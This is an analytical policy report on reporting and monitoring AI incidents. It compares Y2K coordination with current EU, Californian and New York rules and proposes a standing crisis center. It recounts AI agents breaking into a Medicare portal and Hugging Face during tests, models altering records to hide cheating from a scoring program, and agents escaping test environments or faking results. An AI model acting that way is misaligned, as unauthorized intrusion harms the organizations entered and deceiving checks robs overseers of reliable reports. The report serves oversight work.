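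The government had OpenAI's message for the final nine days. OpenAI had sent it to an address meant for tips from the public, and staff found it in a daily check about 35 hours later. They spent the next working days confirming that the weakness existed before alerting the Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. Checking first was reasonable for an ordinary tip, which might be wrong. But they also rated the incident "low" in impact, which gave them little reason to call the officials responsible for AI.

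On 19 September, an aide to the responsible minister asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute. The agency's security chief said it had not, because his team had focused on the incident as a cybersecurity matter. He had dealt with the part that mattered for his job. For anyone tracking incidents nationally, it also mattered that an AI agent had caused this one, because the same company might have been running many more like it.

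OpenAI disclosed the next hack much faster. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had begun monitoring models in real time during training, with an alarm for unauthorized internet use. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that this had allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales about the later hack within 48 hours. Much of the earlier delay was evidently avoidable.

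### Breaches that companies found by looking back

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach because the later attack on Hugging Face had prompted it to search old records. By October, it was reviewing tests dating back to November 2025. Information Age reported that OpenAI was using about 7,000 dedicated processors to search some 50 petabytes of data, costing more than $500,000 a day. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of security incidents involving misaligned agents.

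Other developers had similar incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest at least three months later. Anthropic also searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government websites and told the inquiry it found none.

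There is less evidence about Google. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news item about the Medicare case, mentions that Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. It calls this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's tests went back to April. It is unclear how long it took the affected companies to learn of either developer's breaches.

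### How the conditions of 1999 compare

| Condition at the rollover | Shared model or provider fails | Agents act without authorization | Someone misuses AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known date | No | Partly, since developers schedule their tests | No |
| Recognizable symptom | Yes for an outage, no for wrong answers | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Warning from places affected earlier | Only if updates go out in stages | Possible, if developers share earlier incidents | Possible, if attackers reuse a method |
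| No opponent | Yes | Not reliably | No |
| Reporters who gain by reporting | Customers do; providers usually must admit an outage | Weakly | Victims weakly; providers somewhat |

The date of the Y2K rollover was known in advance, so the ICC needed senior officials for only about a week and could borrow them. No AI provider can say when it will have an outage, and an attacker can choose a holiday weekend. Developers do know when they run hacking tests with safeguards turned off, as OpenAI was doing in July, and those hours deserve closer attention. But knowing the test schedule would have helped less in the Medicare case, where the agent was doing research that nobody expected to involve hacking.

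Y2K monitors looked for recognizable symptoms, such as power or telephone outages. The same checks would have caught the CrowdStrike outage and would catch a failure at a large AI provider. But Hugging Face and Medicare both kept serving their users while agents were inside their systems, so both would have stayed green under the ICC's exception-based reporting. The ICC's database likewise could not have revealed the stolen passwords in 2000.

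New Zealand reached midnight 18 hours before Washington, so it could give early warning of failures, and everyone knew which places would come next. Earlier AI incidents can also serve as warnings, but only if someone notices them in time. The Medicare breach came 22 days before the agents entered Hugging Face. If OpenAI had recognized the breach within a week, it would have had about two weeks to look for other agents behaving the same way. Instead, people found the Medicare breach because of the Hugging Face incident.

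A provider can get early warning of a faulty update by sending it to a few customers first. CrowdStrike sent its faulty file to all its customers at once. Staged release would help less if an AI update caused wrong answers, because the first customers might not notice them before everyone else received the update.

A date fault did not react to the people looking for it, but an AI model can try to hide what it did. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own records so that a test's scoring program would not detect cheating. They were trying to deceive the scoring program, not Hugging Face's security staff, but this still made the records less trustworthy. The models usually wrote about these plans openly in their chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it acts, so OpenAI could search for them. Hugging Face could not, because it had only the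 traces left on its own servers.

A human attacker has stronger reasons to hide. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organizations. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September because the attackers were using its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider could have noticed, and only the targets could have raised the alarm.

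Companies had more to gain from reporting problems in 1999 than AI developers do now. Trade associations got other industries' reports in return for their own, and their members had some legal protection. An AI developer that reports a breach gets bad publicity and perhaps an official investigation. Fortune (2026) described how OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier that year. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

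OpenAI's public explanation, in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, was that the industry had no "clear standard" for reporting misalignment. That may explain some hesitation about what to publish, but a company hardly needs an industry standard to tell a website's owner that its agents have taken over the site. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could decide whether to notify anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. They said they would welcome a legal duty to report, which Australia had promised but not yet created by mid-November. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) makes the same point about the review behind that duty.

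Victims may also prefer silence. On 18 September, the security chief at Services Australia planned to seek OpenAI's agreement that neither side would publish without the other's consent, because his team was still checking its logs. But if Hugging Face had waited for a similar agreement in July, it would have had nobody to ask, and OpenAI might have taken longer to find its own agents.

### Whether ordinary monitoring would be enough

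Security teams and outage trackers already look for intrusions and outages, so a skeptic could argue that AI crises need no special watch. An AI agent that breaks into a server has to use the same networks as a human intruder, and an outage stops work whether or not the failed software contains AI. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) offered some support for this view in April, when it concluded that existing defenses, properly implemented, still hinder AI-enabled attacks. But that conclusion was about stopping attacks, and a defense can slow an intruder without anyone noticing the intruder.

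People can notice outages without a government center. Users noticed the CrowdStrike failure and the ChatGPT outages, and the companies could identify the cause. A center would add information about which essential services had stopped, but existing emergency offices could also collect that.

Ordinary monitoring partly worked at Hugging Face. Its security system found the intruder within days, and its staff shut the intruder out without knowing who it was. The alerts inside OpenAI also came from conventional security tools. But neither company could have identified the source so quickly from its own records alone. Until the companies compared findings on 20 July, Hugging Face had reason to look for a criminal, and OpenAI was still running the tests that had produced the attack.

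Ordinary monitoring failed in the Medicare case. Services Australia's round-the-clock security operations center did not detect the agent in June. At the inquiry, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's e-mail. OpenAI's own security team also missed it for weeks. A search of the agents' records eventually revealed the breach, and no outside security team could have made that search.

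The harm was small because the portal held only statistics, not because anyone was watching. Organizations do tend to guard their most valuable systems more closely, so they may be more likely to notice an attack on one, and a power cut is obvious without an analyst. But an agent that quietly copied credentials from a more valuable system could also go unnoticed until someone used them.

Some incidents leave no trace that a network monitor would detect. A faked result, for example, looks like finished work until someone checks it. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

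The best evidence for combining records comes from the more than 100 organizations that OpenAI notified. Some had presumably noticed something odd already, though how many is not known. Each would have seen, at most, one minor intrusion on its own system. Only OpenAI could see that the incidents had a common source, much as SANS had recognized the Lion worm from the combined logs of volunteers. In 2026, however, OpenAI held most of the relevant records, and its own agents had caused the incidents.

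## Which AI incidents must now be reported, to whom and how fast

AI developers hold most of the records of what their agents have done, so whether anyone else gets an early warning depends largely on what the law requires developers to report. The European Union and California already require developers of the most advanced models to report some incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Under all three laws, the reports go mainly to officials in the jurisdiction that passed the law. None of the laws expressly requires a developer to tell a foreign government that the developer's agents have broken into its computers.

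### The rules side by side

| Channel | Trigger | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient | Who else sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICC, 1999–2000 (for comparison) | The schedule itself, or a significant change in service from any cause | Federal agencies, states, localities and industry bodies | Twice a day, and whenever status changed significantly | ICC | Federal agencies and organizations that shared information; the public saw summaries |
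| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (in practice from December 2027) | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Provider of the system | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | European Commission; no automatic publication |
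| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Companies that signed the code and whose models pose "systemic risk" | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No automatic publication or notice to governments outside the EU |
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | The state may inform the federal government; the public gets an anonymized yearly summary |
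| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Largely the same as California's | Developers of the most advanced models | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The public gets a yearly report |
| OECD common reporting framework | An AI incident | Nobody has to | None | None fixed | Depends on who adopts the form |

Organizations could tell the ICC whether a service was working without knowing why it had failed. Under the AI rules, a company must first decide that its AI was involved and that the harm was serious enough to report. Most deadlines start only when the company learns of the incident, so they are longer than they look. OpenAI took up to 54 days to learn that its agent had entered the Medicare portal.

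### Europe's two duties

The AI Act (2024), the EU's main law on AI, has one reporting duty for high-risk systems and another for the largest general-purpose models. High-risk systems include AI that screens job applicants, helps run a power grid or works as a safety component in a medical device. An agent asked to research medical spending would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 73 of the act covers high-risk systems. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report once it has established that the system caused the harm or was reasonably likely to have caused it. The figures in the table are deadlines, and the two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several member states. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Organizations that use the system, such as hospitals, must tell the provider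 immediately if they identify a serious incident.

The reporting duty in Article 73 has little practical effect yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 is in a different chapter from the rules that define a high-risk system, but it covers almost nothing until those rules apply.

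Article 55 of the AI Act matters more for OpenAI's incidents, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. Since August 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office "without undue delay". The act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duty with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

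The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, defines "without undue delay" as specific deadlines in days. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused, but Article 55 still binds companies that have not signed. The code's most useful addition is the five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A company must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves an incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

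The code's deadline is counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. On 20 July, OpenAI identified its agents in the Hugging Face attack, so a five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July, two weeks after the agents got in. OpenAI announced its role publicly four days earlier, on 21 July. The code would have mattered more in the Medicare case, where OpenAI waited at least 29 days after documenting the incident to tell the Australian government.

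### California's four incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury
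- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An intrusion that hurts nobody and does modest damage therefore falls outside the first three categories. The fourth category requires no injury, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's models sometimes altered their own records to hide cheating from a scoring program. It is arguable whether that deceived the developer and whether it showed a higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI makes the initial judgment.

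Developers report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. The office is a sensible recipient for urgent warnings, but the ordinary 15-day deadline is too slow for emergency work. The ICC's entire period for collecting scheduled reports was 11 days. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the office, so employees and victims don't have to rely on the developer.

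California officials may forward a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the list does not include foreign governments. California also exempts the reports from public-records requests. The yearly summaries, which begin in 2027, will combine incidents and remove names, so they will be little help to anyone trying to match a strange log entry with a known incident.

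New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will give officials reports of the same narrow group of events as California's law, but much sooner. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the state then amended it to follow California's definitions more closely. She described the deadline as 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. Developers will probably still not have to report a quiet intrusion.

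### A common form with no recipient

If one incident led to reports in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany, officials would need to recognize that all three described the same event. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) could help. It lists 29 pieces of information that a report can include, such as the harm, the people affected, the model and the task it was doing. Seven of the 29 are mandatory for anyone using the framework.

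The OECD framework is closer to the IYCC's standard form than to a reporting law, although the IYCC also ran a website where countries posted their forms. The framework does not require anyone to fill in its form, and it does not name an office that must receive it. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, published in September 2025, aimed to be compatible with the OECD's work, so the form may spread through laws that do set deadlines.

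### The American plan and the institutes' network

In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) that would receive some of this information. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models. The center would share information about AI security threats among American infrastructure industries, much as the centers Richard Clarke promoted in 2000 did within single industries.

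The AI-ISAC could do part of what the ICC did by sharing warnings across industries, since a threat to a bank might also concern a power company. But the plan set no opening date and did not require developers to report incidents. It dealt with threats to American infrastructure, so an American AI agent in a foreign government's server might not have seemed relevant. CISA, the part of the Department of Homeland Security with the most experience of this work, is also short of staff.

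Governments also have a network of AI safety and security institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. It started in San Francisco in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States as members, but not China. The members have run joint tests and compared their methods. In December 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

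The new name describes the network's work accurately. Its staff can understand a technical report about an agent, and they know whom to call in other countries, which the national Y2K coordinators found very useful. But the members have not publicly committed to passing on incidents within a set time. Australia belonged to the network, but its AI Safety Institute learned of the Medicare breach eight days after staff at another agency had seen OpenAI's e-mail.

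### The line between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the agreement from the Chinese side the next day. The two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. In the American statement, both concern "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI.

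US and Chinese officials had already held a first round of AI talks during trade negotiations in New York. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the round, according to 华尔街见闻's report on a Chinese Commerce Ministry briefing, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. By 21 September, Bessent had told an American television channel that the two sides had agreed on a hotline for AI security incidents, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026).

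It is unclear whether the November round took place, but Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should communicate more closely to guard against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* noted that the leaders had announced no major breakthrough.

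Bessent stressed afterward that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The agreement also would not tell an official what to do about an agent that had broken into a server.

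The leaders' meeting may not have been the promised round. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed a separate dialogue for 27 November and were still discussing its agenda and participants. Neither government appears to have announced that this dialogue took place.

Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but the people who would answer alerts around the clock have not been publicly identified. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a direct way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The governments may have settled these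 matters privately, but a company that discovered an incident could not rely on that.

The two governments also have not published a definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Wu and the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who described the situation in which such a line could be most useful. LaRoche said that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in one country, it was unclear how the other country could assure it that this was not a deliberate attack.

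The two governments would need more than a telephone for this. The country whose systems had been entered would want evidence that the agents were acting without orders, and most of that evidence would be in a private company's records. American officials might not have seen those records. Even if they had, Chinese officials would have reason to doubt records selected by the suspected attacker, just as Russian officials would have had reason to doubt the American missile data in Colorado.

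The trade talks were a convenient place for the dialogue because Bessent and He already had a reason to meet regularly and their teams knew each other. But trade is where the two governments quarrel most. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. The talks went ahead, which is encouraging, but a worse dispute could interrupt them. It is therefore safer if the people who handle urgent warnings do not depend on the next tariff agreement.

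### An American agent in a Kenyan server

Suppose an AI agent made by a California company is collecting figures on health spending. It gets into a server at Kenya's health ministry and copies unpublished statistics. Nobody in Kenya notices. The company finds the intrusion in its records on Monday, 1 March 2027, and determines the same day that its agent was responsible.

In a second version, the agent also disables a hospital's computer system, and a patient dies as a result. The company learns all of this on the same Monday. The table gives the company's reporting deadlines under each set of rules, assuming it has signed the EU code.

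| Recipient | The agent copies statistics | A patient dies |
|---|---|---|
| New York's office | Probably no report | Thursday, 4 March |
| EU AI Office | Saturday, 6 March, if the breach counts as serious | Saturday, 6 March, or earlier if the hospital counts as critical infrastructure |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Probably no report | Tuesday, 16 March |
| Kenya's government | No right to a report | No clear right to a report |
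| Governments with similar servers | No right to a report | No right to a report |

The company would probably not report the copied statistics to New York or California, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. If the agent had deceived the company to get past its monitoring, the fourth kind of critical safety incident might apply, and the company would have to decide whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A cautious lawyer might advise reporting anyway, but the law would not clearly require it.

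The EU's AI Office would be most likely to receive a report of the first version. Even there, the company could argue that copying a few statistics was not a serious breach, and that European rules do not cover an incident that took place entirely in Kenya. The Commission might reject both arguments, but the dispute could easily last longer than five days.

If the AI Office did learn of the intrusion, it would not have to tell Kenya. European officials must keep such reports confidential, although the AI Act lets them exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under a suitable agreement. California's officials could inform Washington, and American diplomats could then call Nairobi. Kenya belongs to the institutes' network, so a colleague abroad might also call its officials informally, but nobody would be obliged to take any of these steps.

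A death would change the result most in the United States, where the company would have to report to both states. California's 24-hour rule might also apply if the disabled system still put other patients in imminent danger. The company would then have until Tuesday, 2 March, to inform an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction. A Kenyan agency might well qualify, but the company would choose which authority to inform and could probably satisfy the rule by calling one in the United States.

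Ordinary data-breach laws would not fill the gap, because they usually require the organization that held the data to report, and here the ministry does not know that anything has happened. The company responsible for the intrusion does know, and it could e-mail the ministry, as OpenAI eventually e-mailed Services Australia. The reporting duty that Australia has promised would protect Australia but not Kenya.

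The other governments in the last row may have the most to gain from a warning, but none of the laws requires anyone to send them one. If the agent got in through a weakness in widely used software, health ministries elsewhere could check their own servers, much as an Ohio utility could have checked its controllers after a failure in New Zealand. China could be running the same software, but nobody outside the two governments can say whether this incident would be serious enough for the American side to use its channel, because no definition of an incident has been published.

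### Complete reports or early ones

Regulators have good reasons to want complete reports. To prevent similar incidents, they need to know why an agent acted as it did, and finding out may take weeks of studying its records. Early accounts are also often wrong. When Hugging Face first described the attack on its systems, it assumed that somebody had ordered it. If the target had been a Chinese power company and the first report had gone to Beijing, the same mistake could have caused a diplomatic crisis.

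Companies also want legal certainty. They need to know when staying silent breaks the law, because reporting a vague suspicion may create evidence for a lawsuit over something their model did not do. A trigger such as a death makes it clear when they must report. If every odd action by an agent required a report, lawyers would probably advise companies to report everything, and a small office receiving thousands of reports could miss the important one.

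But a complete report usually comes too late for the people who could limit the damage. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two days, so even a report filed within New York's 72-hour deadline could have arrived after they had gone. A 15-day report would have been useful only for finding out what they had taken. The victim of an intrusion can start work once it knows which of its machines the agent reached, when, and whom to call at the developer. It can then search its own logs and may be able to correct the developer's account.

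Officials can require both a fast first report and a fuller one later, as existing law does. Under the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity (2022), a power company or hospital that suffers a significant incident sends an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. In the early warning, the company or hospital may report only that an incident has happened and whether it suspects a malicious act. The AI Act and the code of practice also allow an incomplete first report, and California lets developers amend theirs.

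The harder disagreement is over when the reporting period should start. If it starts when a company has established the cause, a thorough investigation can delay the first warning for weeks without breaking any deadline. Starting it when the company reasonably suspects an incident would improve the response but produce more false alarms.

Reporting early is also riskier for a company when the recipient can punish it. The ICC could not fine the companies it heard about. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, will help decide whether a developer that reports to it broke the AI Act. California exempts the reports from public-records requests, but SB 53 does not bar the state from using a report against the company that sent it.

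In the Medicare case, an early warning would have created fairly little work. If OpenAI had written to Services Australia on 12 August with only the portal's address and the date of the access, staff would have had to check a tip that might have been wrong, but they could have taken the portal offline about four weeks sooner.

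## How a standing center for AI crises could work

Once a company gives an early warning, someone still has to get it to the right staff and work out who else is at risk. A standing center, with permanent staff, could do both. AI developers would report what their systems had done, and essential services would report what had stopped working. The center would compare these reports and warn anyone who might be next. The Y2K centers tested some of the parts it would need, and researchers and governments have proposed others since 2025.

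### A register of shared models

To spot a shared failure, the center would need to know which essential services relied on which AI models. A fault in one hospital's records software looks isolated until somebody notices that three other hospitals use the same model. Experience with Y2K supports keeping a list of these dependencies. International Paper found its defective circuit boards quickly in 2000 because its mill had already surveyed its equipment. When the computers at New Zealand's Comalco smelter failed in 1996, a list of plants with the same computers would have identified its sister plant in Tasmania.

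An inventory of circuit boards stays accurate until somebody replaces a board, but a provider can replace an AI model overnight. A water company also may not know that its rented billing software sends customers' questions to another company's model. The register would therefore have to cover suppliers' suppliers, and providers would have to tell the center when they changed a model that essential services used.

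*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four AI crisis exercises that RAND, an American research organization, ran from spring 2025. Current and former officials and outside analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players learned a week later that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. They wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable systems but did not know which these were, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which is far too broad to identify the systems to disconnect.

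European officials had the same difficulty. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. National agencies had never assessed how exposed their infrastructure was to such attacks, so they could not decide what to protect first.

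A complete register would also help an attacker, who could look up which model the most hospitals depend on and sabotage it. The center could reduce this risk by recording only the provider, the model and a telephone number, and leaving technical details with each owner. It could start with power, water, hospitals and banks. EU law already requires banks to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, so some of the work is done.

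### Telling a shared failure from bad luck

In the autumn of 1999, the US Information Coordination Center (ICC) was still working out what counted as normal. A standing center would have time to measure this. It would need both that measurement and the register, as an invented example shows.

Suppose 200 organizations report to the center. On any day, each has a 1 percent chance of turning yellow, the ICC's rating for reduced service, for reasons unrelated to the others. The center should expect an average of two yellows a day. It will see six or more on about six days a year by chance, so an alarm set at six would go off about every two months without any wider problem.

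Now divide the 200 into five groups of 40, according to the AI provider they use, and sound the alarm when four in one group are yellow. The chance of exactly *k* yellows in a group is

P(*k*) = C(40, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(40 − *k*)

where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* organizations from 40. The chance of four or more is what remains after subtracting the chances of none, one, two and three:

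1 − 0.6690 − 0.2703 − 0.0532 − 0.0068 ≈ 0.0007

Multiplying the unrounded figure by five groups and 365 days gives about 1.25 false alerts a year. The Poisson formula, a common shortcut for rare events, gives 1.4.

The grouped alarm also detects a real fault sooner. The last column of the table shows the case where a faulty model has turned four of its 40 users yellow and everyone else still has the ordinary 1 percent chance of being yellow.

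| Alarm rule | False alerts a year | Chance of an alarm when a faulty model affects four users |
|---|---|---|
| Six yellows among all 200 | About 6 | 58 percent |
| Seven yellows among all 200 | About 1.6 | 31 percent |
| Four yellows in one provider's group | About 1.25 | 100 percent |

With the national threshold of six, the center would need two unrelated failures elsewhere before it noticed the faulty model. Raising the threshold to seven would reduce false alerts but delay the alarm further.

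These figures assume that the organizations fail independently, which they often will not. If a storm raised each organization's chance of trouble to 5 percent for a day, there would be about a 52 percent chance that at least one of the five groups would set off an alarm, even though every model was working. Two such days a year would roughly double the number of false alerts. Two providers might also rent the same data center, or a news story about one model might prompt its users to look harder for faults. Staff could catch some of these cases by checking whether several groups had worsened together, which would suggest a cause outside any one model.

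One or two false alerts a year would do little harm if the center responded first by telephoning the provider, but much more if each one led to a public warning. The larger weakness is that the alarm depends on users noticing a problem. A model could give wrong drug doses in fluent prose without any user reporting a yellow status.

Financial regulators already use both ideas in the example. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) points out that EU rules make financial firms add together computer incidents with the same root cause. Firms also compare fraud losses with a baseline and respond when the losses exceed a set tolerance. The paper recommends the same approach for harms that AI causes continuously, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, where an unusual change in the rate is more informative than another case.

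### What should prompt a report

The ICC asked each organization for two reports a day over 11 days. At that pace, 200 organizations would send a standing center 146,000 reports a year, and people would soon file them without checking their systems. The center should instead ask for a report when service changes. An automatic signal every few hours could confirm that the reporting link worked. A break in the signal would be a reason to telephone, as a missing report was for the ICC.

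Developers would instead have to report what their own systems had done. On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable risk of a control incident but did not become one. Neither definition requires a death or a billion dollars of damage, so they would cover many events that California's reporting law leaves out.

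The word "uninstructed" is hard to apply quickly. The agencies exclude actions that an outsider caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent read, and a company may need weeks to find out whether that happened. The ICC avoided this problem by asking for incidents whatever their cause. A center for AI crises should do the same and classify them later.

Gomez and colleagues would escalate an event at once, even before anyone was hurt, if a model helped someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, if someone stole a model's weights, or if a developer lost control of a model. They tested their eight criteria on ten incidents. Five qualified for an international response, two for a lower-level alert, and three for neither. One of the five was a surge of sexual deepfakes that reached about 6,700 images an hour. No single image would have qualified, but the criteria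 let assessors group incidents with the same cause. Because the researchers applied their own criteria, the test is better evidence of where the logic fails than of how a busy duty officer would apply it.

Using existing reporting channels would be cheaper than creating new ones, but they may miss some AI incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that an incident involving no personal data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may trigger none of the existing reporting duties, however serious it is.

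### Checking the developer's account

In 1999, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem compared companies' reports on their own readiness to students grading their own tests. The ICC's desk officers could at least check a report of a power cut by phoning people in the area. The best evidence about an AI agent is usually in its developer's records, which outsiders cannot see. Officials in the European exercises had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was, and they were not confident in their assessments.

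The center would need a legal right to request particular records, and staff who could read them. Its first check could involve only comparing the victim's findings with the developer's. OpenAI and Hugging Face did this directly, but a center could do it for a victim that had no contacts at the developer. Explaining why the agent acted as it did could wait for a longer investigation.

Even this would require scarce expertise. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the yearly budget of the US Commerce Department's AI testing office at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. American companies released 59 notable models in 2025, while British companies released one.

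### What two warning treaties can compel

Governments have already agreed to warn one another about disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents. The World Health Organization (WHO) administers the 2005 International Health Regulations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relays warnings under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster.

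| | Health regulations | Nuclear convention |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Certain diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, always; other events that meet at least two of four tests, such as being unusual or likely to spread abroad | An accident whose radioactive release may cross a border and affect safety in another country |
| Deadline | 48 hours to assess the event, then 24 hours to notify WHO | "Forthwith", with no number of hours |
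| Who must hear | WHO | Countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, and the IAEA itself |
| Powers | WHO can ask about unofficial reports and expect a first reply within 24 hours; it can declare an emergency and make non-binding recommendations | The IAEA can pass on information and request more; the convention gives it no power to inspect |

The health system failed badly during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa despite early warning. WHO knew of the outbreak in Guinea by late March 2014 but did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, when more than 900 people had died. The delay came from the people who had to decide what the reports meant, so faster reporting would not have prevented it.

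The nuclear convention failed in a different way. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and no country acknowledged releasing it. Later studies traced the cloud to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its Mayak nuclear complex was the source. The levels were too low to endanger people elsewhere in Europe, so a government could argue that it had no duty to report. Other countries knew of the release only because they had their own detectors. No such detector exists for an AI agent that copies a file and leaves, so access to developers' records matters more.

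An AI center could borrow from both treaties. A power like WHO's to act on unofficial reports would let the center question a developer after a tip from a journalist, an employee or a victim, and expect a reply the next day. A duty to notify the affected country directly, as in the nuclear treaty, would help in cases like the imagined intrusion in Kenya, where current laws send reports to New York, California or Brussels. Neither treaty offers a good way to punish a government that stays silent.

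### Who should get the warning

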